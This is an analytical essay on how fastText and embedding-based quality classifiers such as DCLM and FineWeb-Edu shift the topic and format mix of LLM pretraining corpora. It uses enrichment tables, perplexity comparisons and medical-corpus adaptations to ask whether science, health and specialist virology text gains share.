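Because fastText's arithmetic is simple, researchers can calculate how much each word contributes to a page's score. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists "Why", "Answer:", "assistant.", "Question:" and "Describe" among the words with the most influence on a high DCLM score. fastText splits text at spaces, so "Answer:" and "Answer" are different features. The five listed words, none of which names a subject, reflect the format of the training examples. The word "assistant." probably comes from stock instructions telling a model to be a helpful assistant.

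*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, tested the format more directly. The researchers wrote out each question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a separate page with its solution. They then added these pages to a large web corpus and ranked everything with several classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked all of the added pages in the top 5%. The researchers suggest that it gives high scores to short questions followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, a format common in benchmarks.

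The classifier may raise the share of leaked test questions in training data, but leaks probably do not explain DCLM's results. Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline and trained a new model, which scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with 51.8 for the original. But text in the style of exam questions would have survived that removal and may still help a model on exams.

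A page can score well without being about science, because question-and-answer prose can cover any topic. The school page on vaccination from the earlier example should score well because it has four questions and answers. The research abstract covers the same biology but would probably score poorly, because it asks no question and explains little. The mattress advert would presumably score poorly too. But a page on the same site that answered "Why does my new mattress smell?" in a few clear paragraphs might score very well and displace the abstract. These are guesses based on how the classifier works.

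A page's subject still affects its score through the mix of reference texts, and code is the clearest example. Ma and colleagues selected 40% of about 30 million web pages with each of three methods, then used a simple detector to count the pages related to code. Random selection kept 1,003 such pages, the DCLM classifier kept 1,544, and their own method, which selects for diversity, kept 1,879. They fault the classifier for keeping too little code because their method kept more, but the classifier still raised code's share, with an enrichment factor of about 1.5 against random selection.

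The detector evidently caught only obvious code pages, about one page in 12,000 in the random selection, so the exact factor may be off. The increase in code fits the large share of code in OpenHermes. Two other quality classifiers in the same test kept fewer code pages than random selection did. The share of biology could rise or fall, depending on how much biology the reference texts contain and how biology pages are written.

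### News at the bottom, noise at the top

Seo and colleagues also trained their own DCLM-style classifier, with OpenHermes and the Reddit answers as the wanted text and RefinedWeb as the ordinary web, and examined the pages with the most extreme scores. Many of the pages given a 0% probability of being wanted text were well-formed and resembled news articles, including one that listed donations by fashion companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many pages given a probability of 100% were meaningless scripts. The team checked its code and concluded that the classifier did behave this way.

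They offer two explanations. First, news is common in RefinedWeb and largely absent from the question-and-answer collections, so the model may have learned to count a news style against a page. Second, OpenHermes contains a lot of code and mathematics, which are rarer on the web. A model as simple as fastText can recognise the symbols but cannot tell whether they make sense, so it can mistake strings of junk for code.

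The averaging step may make this worse, because a short page of symbols has few features, so a handful with extreme vectors can determine its score. Length can also mislead classifiers in other ways. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, another collection of assistant answers, scored shorter texts higher because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. They tried to correct this by retraining with a minimum length for the OpenOrca examples.

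Seo and colleagues were proposing a competing filter, and their case analysis gives examples but no rates and covers only the two ends of the ranking. A news article that scores 0% is excluded just like one that scores anywhere else below the cut-off, so the important number is the share of news that reaches the top 10%, which they did not measure. Their explanation for the low scores is still convincing because it follows from the choice of training examples. An accurate newspaper report on a measles outbreak could be dropped from the corpus while a question-and-answer page about measles stays in, even if both contain the same facts.

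## How much the filters raise science and health text

Web crawls don't label pages by subject, so measuring a filter's effect on science text requires labelling the pages first. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe a tool for this called WebOrganizer. They used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens, scored the pages with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and compared the mix of subjects before and after filtering. Science and technology rose from 4.1% of tokens to 15.8% under the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 8.4% under the DCLM classifier. Health rose from 6.5% to 14.3% and 7.6%, respectively.

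### How WebOrganizer labels a page

WebOrganizer labels each page with one of 24 topics, for its subject, and one of 24 formats, for its style, purpose and origin. Our hospital page on vaccination would probably get the topic Health and the format Knowledge Article, which covers neutral writing from moderated platforms like Wikipedia or from reputable sources. The team, from Princeton University and the Allen Institute for AI, based the categories on common themes in existing web directories. They then had Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct sort sample pages and revised the definitions after reading the results.

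The Science & Technology topic includes physics, chemistry, biology, environmental science, mathematics, statistics, biotechnology and engineering. Health includes medicine, wellness, mental health, nutrition science and veterinary science. Biology is therefore split between the two, and neither is mostly biology. Each page gets only its most prominent topic. Lessons count under the subject they teach, so a school biology page counts as science even though education has its own topic.

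Labelling the whole corpus with a 405-billion-parameter model would have cost too much, so the team trained two 140-million-parameter classifiers, one for topics and one for formats, that take a page's text and web address as input. The team trained them first on a million labels from a much smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 from the large one.

The team tested the small classifiers on 10,000 held-out pages, counting only those where the large model, Llama, had put at least 75% probability on a single label (86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats). On those pages, the small classifiers agreed with Llama 93.5% of the time for topics and 91.8% for formats. In the worst category, agreement fell to 87.1% for topics and 80.5% for formats. It is presumably lower still on the ambiguous pages that the test left out. Llama's own labels changed on 2% to 3% of the pages when the team shuffled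 the order of the categories and examples in its prompt. All these figures measure agreement with Llama, so they don't reveal mistakes that Llama makes consistently.

### Which topics grow and which shrink

The team started with 1.64 trillion raw tokens from Common Crawl and used rule-based filters and deduplication to reduce them to the 200-billion-token corpus. For each quality classifier, it then selected the highest-scoring pages, up to 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. Both classifiers ranked the same pages and kept the same amount of text, so any difference between the two selections comes from the scores.

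The table gives each topic's share of tokens in percent for 15 of the 24 topics. The number in brackets is the enrichment factor.

| Topic | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 (3.8) | 8.4 (2.0) |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 (2.2) | 7.6 (1.2) |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 (4.0) | 3.2 (1.4) |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 (1.7) | 5.7 (1.2) |
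| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 (1.6) | 3.5 (0.6) |
| Software Development | 2.2 | 3.6 (1.6) | 4.8 (2.2) |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 (1.2) | 7.7 (1.6) |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 (1.1) | 12.4 (1.6) |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.7 (0.5) | 5.9 (0.8) |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 (0.5) | 2.4 (0.4) |
| Travel | 3.3 | 1.3 (0.4) | 1.2 (0.4) |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 (0.2) | 8.8 (1.1) |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 (0.2) | 3.8 (0.5) |
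| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 (0.2) | 4.7 (1.5) |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.3) |

Science and health together make up 10.6% of the corpus before filtering, 30.1% after the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 16.0% after the DCLM classifier. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also changes the overall mix of subjects far more. The topics that grew under it gained about 36 percentage points in total, and science and health account for more than half of that gain. Under the DCLM classifier, the topics that grew gained about 20 points, of which science and health account for little more than five.

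The topics that grow under the FineWeb-Edu classifier are mostly school subjects. History has the largest enrichment factor, slightly ahead of science, which fits a prompt that refers to school curricula but names no subject. Under the DCLM classifier, politics gains the most percentage points and software development has the largest factor, consistent with the earlier finding that this classifier kept more code pages than random selection did. Entertainment and games also grow, perhaps because people often ask about them on Reddit, the source of half the classifier's reference texts.

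The DCLM figure for health is weak evidence of any change. The share rises by only 1.1 points, and a labeller with an error rate of several percent could produce that rise if it made mistakes more often on one side of the cut-off. The changes in science are much too large to be explained by such errors.

Health text also includes very different kinds of page. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which describes the making of a medical web corpus, notes that scientific papers and clinical guidelines sit beside wellness blogs and commercial health pages. Its example is a scientific review and a promotional blog post about the same food supplement, which can have the same subject label but very different value for training. The corpus's developers therefore score educational quality separately from subject, on a 0–5 scale adapted from FineWeb-Edu's. The mix of health pages may explain why health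 gains less than science under both classifiers, since much of the health text on the web is there to sell something. When a filter doubles the share of health text, it also changes that mix, probably removing clinic adverts and keeping explanations of how vaccines work.

### From shares to retention rates

A filter raises a topic's share of the corpus by removing other topics at a higher rate. The enrichment factor is the topic's retention rate divided by that of the whole corpus, so multiplying it by the overall rate, here 15%, gives the fraction of the topic that the filter keeps. For science under the FineWeb-Edu classifier, that is 3.85 × 15%, or about 58%. The next table shows the same calculation for five topics, with amounts in billions of tokens calculated from the published shares.

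| Topic | In the corpus | Kept by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | Kept by the DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 8.2 | 4.7 (58%) | 2.5 (31%) |
| Health | 13.0 | 4.3 (33%) | 2.3 (18%) |
| History | 4.6 | 2.7 (59%) | 1.0 (21%) |
| Sports & Fitness | 14.6 | 0.5 (3%) | 1.1 (8%) |
| Entertainment | 16.2 | 0.5 (3%) | 2.6 (16%) |
| Whole corpus | 200 | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |

Even the FineWeb-Edu classifier discards more than 40% of science tokens and two-thirds of health tokens. The DCLM classifier discards more than two-thirds of science tokens.

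The model still trains on more science because developers fix the amount of training text in advance. Suppose a developer has the compute to train on 30 billion tokens. A random sample of the unfiltered corpus would contain about 1.2 billion tokens of science, while the FineWeb-Edu selection contains 4.7 billion. The extra science replaces entertainment, sports and other subjects.

A developer with a much larger budget, enough to train on all 200 billion tokens, would cover 8.2 billion tokens of science without the filter, compared with 4.7 billion in the filtered set. Training on the filtered set for the same length of time would repeat it almost seven times, so the model would see more science tokens in total but fewer distinct ones. These counts don't measure whether repeated pages teach as much as new ones.

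No topic can have a retention rate above 100%, so no enrichment factor can exceed one divided by the overall rate. With 15% kept, the maximum is 6.7, and science under the FineWeb-Edu classifier is at more than half of that. Real corpora use stricter cut-offs: FineWeb-Edu keeps 8.7% of FineWeb, which raises the maximum to 11.5, and DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of its pool. If the highest-scoring pages are also the richest in science, the shift in the released corpora is larger than the one in the table. That seems likely for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but it is a guess, and the two projects also started from different pools of text. Wettig and colleagues released their corpus with each page's scores, labels and token count, so anyone can repeat the calculation at a stricter cut-off.

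### Academic pages, news and encyclopedias

The shares by format help answer some questions that could not be answered from the classifiers' design alone. The table again gives percentages of tokens, with enrichment factors in brackets.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 (4.2) | 6.9 (1.9) |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 (3.6) | 4.9 (1.8) |
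| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6 | 13.7 (2.1) | 11.0 (1.7) |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 (1.9) | 5.1 (1.4) |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 1.2 (1.5) | 2.6 (3.2) |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 (0.7) | 5.4 (2.9) |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 (0.5) | 12.4 (1.5) |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 (0.7) | 26.0 (1.1) |
| News Article | 9.0 | 6.7 (0.7) | 3.9 (0.4) |
| Product Page | 11.5 | 4.1 (0.4) | 2.8 (0.2) |

Academic Writing covers research papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews. FineWeb-Edu's prompt set a low school level to hold back pages like these, yet the classifier keeps about 54% of their tokens, nearly the same rate as for science. The instruction evidently did not work as intended, at least at this cut-off. One reason may be that the cut-off, which keeps 15% of the text, is looser than FineWeb-Edu's own. It probably lets in many pages that score 2 after rounding, the score a research abstract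 would get on a plain reading of the prompt. Another reason may be that the classifier scores scholarly-looking text higher than Llama did, as Hugging Face warned. The share table can't distinguish between these explanations.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the share of Knowledge Articles by a larger factor than that of any other format. That fits the rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, in which an encyclopedic style alone was enough to get some pages over the threshold. Some of the rise must also reflect educational value, since encyclopedia articles are more useful for teaching than product pages.

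The DCLM column shows how much news the classifier keeps, which Seo and colleagues left open. The News Article share falls from 9.0% to 3.9%, and the retention rate works out at about 6.5%, less than half the rate for the corpus as a whole. The classifier keeps nearly half of the text in question-and-answer forums, but those forums make up only 2.6% of the selected tokens. Most of the DCLM selection looks rather unlike a textbook, and personal blogs and comment sections together make up 38% of it.

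Product pages nearly vanish under both classifiers, along with the mattress advert.

### How much of the gain comes from the mixture

A filter can raise test scores by changing the mix of subjects and formats, or by choosing better pages within each subject and format. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues measured the mix of topics and formats in the pages each classifier selected, then drew random pages from the original corpus in the same proportions. Each resulting set contains as much science as its filtered counterpart, but its science pages are a random sample. The team trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on roughly 29 billion tokens from each set and averaged their accuracy on nine tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC.

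| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests | Share of the classifier's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 30.3 | 51.6 | |
| **FineWeb-Edu classifier** | 34.3 | 54.2 | 100% |
| Random pages, same topic shares | 32.5 | 52.4 | 29% |
| Random pages, same format shares | 32.8 | 52.5 | 33% |
| Random pages, same topic and format shares | 33.2 | 53.8 | 84% |
| **DCLM classifier** | 33.4 | 55.1 | 100% |
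| Random pages, same topic shares | 31.5 | 51.8 | 9% |
| Random pages, same format shares | 31.4 | 52.0 | 16% |
| Random pages, same topic and format shares | 32.0 | 52.8 | 35% |

A sampler that ignores quality and just picks more encyclopedia articles, academic papers, science and history can therefore recover most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's gain on these tests. It recovers about a third of the DCLM classifier's gain, so most of that classifier's advantage must come from which pages it keeps within a subject and format. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the DCLM classifier may respond to things their categories don't capture, such as misspellings or factual errors. A classifier that uses a bag of word features could plausibly pick up misspellings, but it is harder to see how it would detect factual errors.

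The 84% is uncertain because the whole gain is only 2.6 points. The gap between 84% and 100% is therefore 0.4 points, which a second training run could easily change. The difference between the two classifiers is more reliable, since training on random pages in the FineWeb-Edu proportions gained 2.2 points and training on random pages in the DCLM proportions gained 1.2. The 84% also does not show that science text alone produced the gain, because the mixture raised the shares of history, religion and education too, and the experiment did not vary science separately. Matching the topic shares without the format shares recovered only 29% of the average gain, although it recovered 55% of the gain on MMLU.

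In the same experiment, the team also measured each model's perplexity on pages held back from the unfiltered corpus, where a higher number means a worse prediction of ordinary web text. The model trained on the unfiltered corpus scored 12.1, the one trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection scored 14.7, and the one trained on random pages in the same topic and format proportions as that selection scored 12.9. Most of the difference between filtered and ordinary web text therefore lies within the topic and format categories rather than in their proportions. The science pages that the classifier keeps must differ considerably from the average science page, even though the model trained on random pages did nearly as well on the tests.

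The FineWeb-Edu classifier may be so much more sensitive to subject partly because of the embedding it works from. When Wettig and colleagues sorted the corpus into 24 clusters by embedding, the clusters matched their topic labels far better than their format labels, scoring 0.46 against 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They used a different embedding model from the one in the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but models of this type are built for similar purposes. Such embeddings give a linear regression plenty of information about a page's topic and rather less about its format.

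### FineWeb's own comparison

When Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb-Edu, they checked whether its mix of topics differed from FineWeb's. They converted 50,000 pages from each corpus to embeddings and projected these onto a plane so that similar pages lay close together. A clustering algorithm found the 100 densest groups, and Llama 3.1 70B named each group. The team then compared the size of each group in the two corpora.

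The clusters that grew most included "Education, Learning, Teaching" and "History, Culture, Politics". Those that shrank included "Business, Finance, Law", "Entertainment, Film, Theater" and "Places, Travel, Real Estate". These changes agree well with WebOrganizer's figures, in which the FineWeb-Edu classifier quadruples the share of history and cuts that of entertainment to a fifth. The cluster comparison has the advantage of using the released corpus with its real cut-off.

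Science gains more percentage points than any other topic in WebOrganizer's table, but it is not among the examples that Penedo and colleagues single out. This may be because their method compares clusters by the difference in percentage points, and science could easily split into many small clusters with modest gains. Physics homework and wildlife pages, for example, don't lie close together in an embedding. WebOrganizer puts them under one heading, so it is the better tool for measuring science as a whole.

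In the same paper, Penedo and colleagues compared how well models trained on each corpus predicted Wikipedia articles on different subjects, which gives indirect evidence on biology and health. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on biology, where perplexity fell from 12.7 to 10.2, and on the natural and physical sciences overall, where it fell from 12.9 to 10.5. Results on health were mixed. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on nutrition, public health, self-care and health science, but worse on exercise and human medicine, where perplexity rose from 12.0 to 13.4. They did much worse on arts and entertainment, where it rose from 13.7 to 19.0.

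Better prediction on a subject does not necessarily mean that the corpus contains a larger share of text about it. The team deliberately kept training pages that overlapped with the test articles, because it wanted to see how well each corpus covered each subject, so some of the improvement may come from copies of Wikipedia. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the shares, with a clear gain for biology and an uneven one for health.

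### Measurements on newer corpora

Wettig and colleagues started from a corpus that rule-based filters had already cleaned, and work from 2026 suggests that such filters can also change the share of science. *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates how much text a commonly used set of rules would have removed from each domain of its unfiltered web pages. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in science and engineering, code, and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens across the three. The rules that Mohri and colleagues applied to a sample of Common Crawl removed a little over half of the English text, though the comparison is rough because the rules and the pools differ. Formulas, tables and code break rules about punctuation and repetition, and the Beam developers wrote separate filters for each domain instead.

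If the rules remove a larger share of science than of other subjects, then science makes up more of the raw web than the 4.1% in WebOrganizer's table. Part of the fourfold rise under the FineWeb-Edu classifier would then only restore share that science lost to the rules. The enrichment factor is still correct for the quality classifier alone. To compare a finished corpus with the web, a developer needs to multiply the factors of every step, and for science the earlier ones may be below 1.

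Few newer projects publish shares for biology or health. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares its pipeline with existing corpora on how well it keeps valuable documents in computer science, programming, mathematics and physics, the subjects that matter for tests of reasoning and coding. Its filter raises the corpus's average quality score from 0.302 to 0.436. A final sampling step then shifts the corpus further towards dense, informative text and raises the score to 0.521. In a corpus built this way, the filter is responsible for only part of any change in the subject mix.

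*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that tightens during training, keeping the top 50% of pages in one phase and the top 35% in a later one. Following FineWeb-Edu, the developers score pages for their suitability for school teaching. By the ceiling formula, the filter alone can at most double a topic's share in the earlier phase and multiply it by 2.9 in the later one. Both settings are looser than FineWeb-Edu's. However, the developers also sample from clusters of text that match subjects they want, including science and technical documentation, so the final share of science depends on this sampling as well as on the scores.

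The scores that filters use are also changing. The Amazon paper *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) filters for properties that a single quality score misses. The most useful property was how long a page's information stays valid. The top grade, "completely evergreen", covers scientific laws, mathematical concepts, history and how-to guides, and 84.3% of text with that grade was reference or educational material. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text. The researchers took pages from just below the top tier of a quality ranking that combined three classifiers. In one of these lower tiers, 32.7% of tokens were completely evergreen. A model trained on only those tokens did better at reasoning and coding than one trained on the unfiltered top tier.

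A filter for lasting information would presumably raise the share of science and lower the share of news further than the quality score already does. In WebOrganizer's corpus, the FineWeb-Edu classifier rejected 3.5 billion tokens of science, and if Varshney and colleagues are right about the lower tiers, a good part of that text was worth keeping. Developers who recover it will add back science that a single pass of the classifier removed.

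When a corpus uses topic quotas, as *Olmo 3* does, its builders choose the enrichment factors. For corpora filtered with one threshold across all pages, the shares in WebOrganizer's table remain the best available estimate. However, the table's "science" category includes engineering and mathematics, and it doesn't show how much of the increase is biology.

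## Whether virology and specialist biology rise as well

Virology, the study of viruses, is a small part of biology, and WebOrganizer's science and health labels also cover subjects as distant as physics and diet advice. A large rise in both labels' shares is therefore very weak evidence about virology. Suppose virology made up 1% of the science tokens in WebOrganizer's corpus. If the FineWeb-Edu classifier had discarded every virology token, science would still have risen from 4.1% of tokens to about 15.6%, instead of 15.8%.

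None of the studies described so far reports virology's share of a corpus before and after filtering. WebOrganizer has no virology category. Penedo and colleagues compared clusters of pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu but plotted only those whose share changed by at least half a percentage point, so a topic with 0.1% of FineWeb would have had to grow sixfold to appear. A laboratory may well have measured virology's share without publishing it. The public evidence is indirect and weakly suggests that specialist biology's share rises under the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

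### Two predictions

The FineWeb-Edu prompt targets grade-school material, which suggests that general biology, such as a school page on vaccination, should gain from the filter, while specialist virology, such as a research abstract on antibody levels, should not. But the same classifier more than tripled the share of academic writing in WebOrganizer's corpus, so the share of virology papers should rise too, unless the classifier scores them lower than other papers.

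A topic gains share if the filter keeps a larger fraction of it than of the web as a whole. Most of the web scores very badly, so a topic can gain share without scoring well. The table applies the keep rates from Hugging Face's held-out set to invented mixes of scores for specialist virology pages. In that set, the filter kept 7.5% of all pages and 55% of those that Llama had scored 3.

| Llama's scores for the topic's pages (invented) | Pages kept | Enrichment factor |
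|---|---|---|
| All score 1 | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| Half score 1, half score 2 | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| All score 2 | 7% | 0.9 |
| Nine in ten score 2, one in ten scores 3 | 11.8% | 1.6 |
| Half score 2, half score 3 | 31% | 4.1 |

On a plain reading of the prompt, a research abstract scores 2, perhaps 3. If every specialist page scored 2, the topic's share of the corpus would fall only slightly, and if one in ten scored 3 instead, its share would grow by more than half. The school-level prompt could therefore score individual pages roughly as Penedo and colleagues intended, and specialist virology could still become more common in the corpus.

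The share would fall a lot only if many of the pages scored 1 or 0. This could happen, since many scholarly web pages are journal landing pages with little more than a title and a list of authors. The odds in the table are averages over every subject and are based on pages instead of tokens.

The DCLM classifier does not target a particular educational level. Half of its positive examples are simple explanations from Reddit, which should favour general biology over research papers. Academic writing still gained share under it, but by much less, so specialist biology should also rise less.

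### How well the models predict biology text

The closest thing to a test is Penedo and colleagues' perplexity comparison between models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. If a text has $N$ tokens, and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came $i$-th, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always chose among ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. The fall from 12.7 to 10.2 on Wikipedia's biology pages means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from about 7.9% to 9.8%.

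| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: biology | 12.7 | 10.2 | −20% |
| Wikipedia: nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 | −16% |
| Wikipedia: public health | 12.8 | 11.8 | −8% |
| Wikipedia: health science | 11.5 | 11.0 | −4% |
| Wikipedia: human medicine | 12.0 | 13.4 | +12% |
| Wikipedia: exercise | 11.9 | 14.0 | +17% |
| Wikipedia: arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
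| Research papers (the peS2o collection) | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |
| Research papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Ordinary web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |

The results on research papers matter most here, because the FineWeb-Edu model would probably have been worse at predicting these papers if its training corpus had been stripped of specialist text. The gain is larger on arXiv, but arXiv papers are mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. peS2o covers more fields, including medicine and biology, but the paper gives only one figure for the whole collection, so the gain on virology papers could be larger, smaller or absent.

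The health rows fit the first prediction somewhat better. The gain is smaller for public health than for nutrition, which schools teach, and smaller still for health science, while human medicine shows a loss. However, the exercise row got worse by more than any other health row, and exercise is hardly a specialist subject.

The human medicine row may also be an error. Its two figures match those for its parent category, health and fitness, to three decimal places, while the other health subcategories all have different figures. The mathematics and philosophy rows have the same repetition, so it may come from how the test set or the table was put together.

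A corpus could also contain less specialist virology than before and still train a model that predicts it better, because school biology and virology papers have a lot of vocabulary in common. Better prediction therefore doesn't establish that the share of virology rose.

Another problem is that Penedo and colleagues left copies of test articles in the training data. FineWeb is about 11.5 times the size of FineWeb-Edu, so a page that passed the filter will appear about 11.5 times as often in a FineWeb-Edu sample as in a FineWeb sample of the same size. If the filter kept web copies of Wikipedia's biology articles, the FineWeb-Edu model trained on them far more often and may have memorised parts of them.

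Perplexity on Wikipedia as a whole barely changed, from 12.0 to 12.2 in one collection of articles and from 8.7 to 8.6 in another. Copying could still explain the pattern in the table, because the classifier presumably keeps more copies of articles about cells than of articles about films.

### One cut-off for easy and hard subjects

Emami Gohari and colleagues found a reason to worry about filters that apply a single cut-off to every subject. Their finding concerns readability, which is a different thing from educational quality. They used a formula called McAlpine EFLAW, meant for readers who learned English as a foreign language:

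$$R = \frac{W + M}{S}$$

$W$ is the number of words on the page, $M$ the number of words with three letters or fewer, and $S$ the number of sentences. A higher value means harder text. A page whose sentences average 20 words, six of them short, scores 26.

The team computed this measure for pages from three FineWeb snapshots. Science, education, technology and medical pages had a different spread of values from the corpus as a whole, so a single threshold would have worked poorly for them.

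The same problem could arise inside each category. A threshold that suits science as a whole may be too strict for its most specialised pages, if those pages have the longest sentences. But the formula doesn't measure vocabulary, so a page full of technical terms in short sentences would pass easily. FineWeb-Edu doesn't use a readability formula, but it applies one cut-off to every subject, and its prompt lowers the scores of pages that are too advanced. The GneissWeb result therefore gives the first prediction some support by analogy.

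### Scorers rewritten for medicine and science

Two teams that wanted specialist text adapted the FineWeb-Edu scorer instead of using it unchanged. One team, at the health company Doctolib, built the French medical corpus described in *Where Does the Signal Live?*. It argues that common educational filters favour lay explanations, which dilute specialist vocabulary. This is essentially the first prediction, but the team gives it as a reason for its own method and did not test FineWeb-Edu's scorer on medical pages.

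Its rewritten scale still has five points but rates how useful a page is to medical students and practising clinicians. One point is for specific, dense medical content, and the last is for expert synthesis or guidance that a clinician could act on. Technical detail can therefore raise a page's score on the medical scale and lower it on the original one, which was written with schoolchildren in mind.

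The effect on research text is large. French translations of PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, average 4.10 out of 5 on the medical scale, compared with 2.09 for the French medical pages the team collected from general web sources.

More than half of the words in the medical part of the Doctolib team's main web corpus are on pages that score at least 3. The paper compares this with about 8% for FineWeb-Edu on the general web. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the scales, the languages and the models that supplied the training scores all differ. Before scoring, the team also removed every page that a subject classifier did not label as health, and it credits this step for the higher scores. The comparison doesn't show how French or English medical pages would score under the original prompt.

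The same study does show that educational quality and specialist content are separate things to measure. The team also computed each page's medical-term density, the share of its characters that belong to medical terms. It then trained small French models on differently filtered text and compared them on seven medical language tasks, with the results rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. Models trained on unfiltered medical pages averaged 45. Filtering for an educational score of at least 4 gave 59, filtering for a density of at least 0.1 gave 78, and using both filters gave 81.

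These averages have standard errors of 4 to 15 points, so the ranking of the closer results is unreliable. The models were also encoders, which learn to fill in missing words and are used for tasks like finding drug names in clinical notes. Even so, a scorer written for clinicians apparently missed something that a simple count of medical terms caught, and FineWeb-Edu's scorer is aimed at a much lower educational level.

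The other team, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), wanted to train an existing model further on 73,000 science textbooks and 625,000 research papers. In *SciLitLLM*, they rewrote the FineWeb-Edu prompt to ask about the educational value of a text's scientific knowledge, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 50,000 texts from 0 to 5, and continued training the FineWeb-Edu classifier on those scores. Then they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the collection.

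Their scores can't be compared with FineWeb-Edu's either. Every text in the collection was already scientific, and the filter was meant to remove reference lists and text garbled in the conversion from PDF. Because the filter always drops a quarter of the texts, the scores only rank scientific texts against each other. They can't show how a virology paper would rank against a page about vaccination for schools, or against the rest of the web. In both adaptations, the team changed the target reader before applying the method to specialist text.

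### Pages scored for both quality and subject

The October 2026 study *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* has nearly the data needed to answer this question. Its author, Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation, ran ten classifiers on about three million pages from 532,628 websites in an early 2024 snapshot. The classifiers include the DCLM classifier, a fastText imitation of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and GneissWeb's scorers for science and medical topics. Anyone with these scores could check whether pages with high medical scores pass the quality filters more often than other pages.

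Ostendorff studied how a crawler should divide its effort among websites, so he reports no topic shares before or after filtering. He does report how the scores of these ten classifiers and two multilingual ones correlate on 462,494 of the pages. The GneissWeb topic scorers correlate positively with one another. The FineWeb-Edu imitation correlates most strongly with GneissWeb's general quality scorer. DCLM scores are largely unrelated to the other quality signals, though their correlation with NVIDIA's quality classifier is −0.46.

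The DCLM result is probably weak evidence about English corpora, because the sample covers many languages and the classifier learned from English examples. In this subset, websites that are mainly in English have a median DCLM score of 0.001, against 0.289 for the rest. A developer who filters for English first would never score most pages from those other sites. The imitation of FineWeb-Edu's classifier works from words and the original works from an embedding, so the two could treat technical vocabulary differently.

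A correlation over all pages also can't show what happens to a rare subject, because a topic that makes up 0.1% of the corpus could triple or vanish without noticeably changing the correlation.

In the study, differences between websites, rather than between pages of the same site, account for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier. A journal's pages will therefore tend to pass or fail together, and the amount of specialist virology in a filtered corpus may depend on whether a few large scholarly sites score above the cut-off.

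The crawl may leave out scholarly text. Ostendorff estimates that this crawl left unfetched about 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl knew. He used GneissWeb's filter to measure quality and assumed that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. About 80% of the missing pages were on sites that a keyword search couldn't classify, but among the sites it could classify, news outlets and scholarly repositories were the most common. If scholarly sites are under-crawled, specialist biology starts with a smaller share of the corpus than it has of the web.

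### A measurement that would settle it

Researchers could test whether virology's share rises by running one topic labeller with a virology class on the same crawl before and after each filter. The scored corpus that Wettig and colleagues released has everything this test needs except the virology labels. The labeller should have at least two virology classes, one for explanatory pages and one for research-level text, because the two predictions disagree only about research-level text.

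The main difficulty is labelling a rare subject accurately. In the Doctolib study's main web source, a little over 5% of pages were about health, and 2.7% of those were classed as biomedical and mechanistic science, the closest of the study's 15 classes to laboratory biology. That is about 0.14% of all pages, although the count omits biology pages that the subject classifier labelled as science rather than health. None of the 15 classes is virology, which is presumably rarer still.

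Suppose 1,000 pages in every million are about virology, and a labeller correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of the other pages. It would flag 900 virology pages and about 5,000 others. The measured enrichment factor would mostly reflect the wrongly flagged pages, such as general health advice or articles about computer viruses. Using the same labeller before and after filtering wouldn't cancel the error, because the filter also changes how many of those other pages there are.

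Running the labeller only on pages already marked as science or health would greatly reduce wrong flags. Those topics hold 10.6% of the tokens in WebOrganizer's corpus, and if they hold about the same share of pages, wrong flags would fall to roughly 525 per million. The labeller would then miss virology filed under other topics, such as news coverage of a pandemic. People or a larger model should also check random samples of the flagged pages from before and after the filter, and use the results to correct the two counts.

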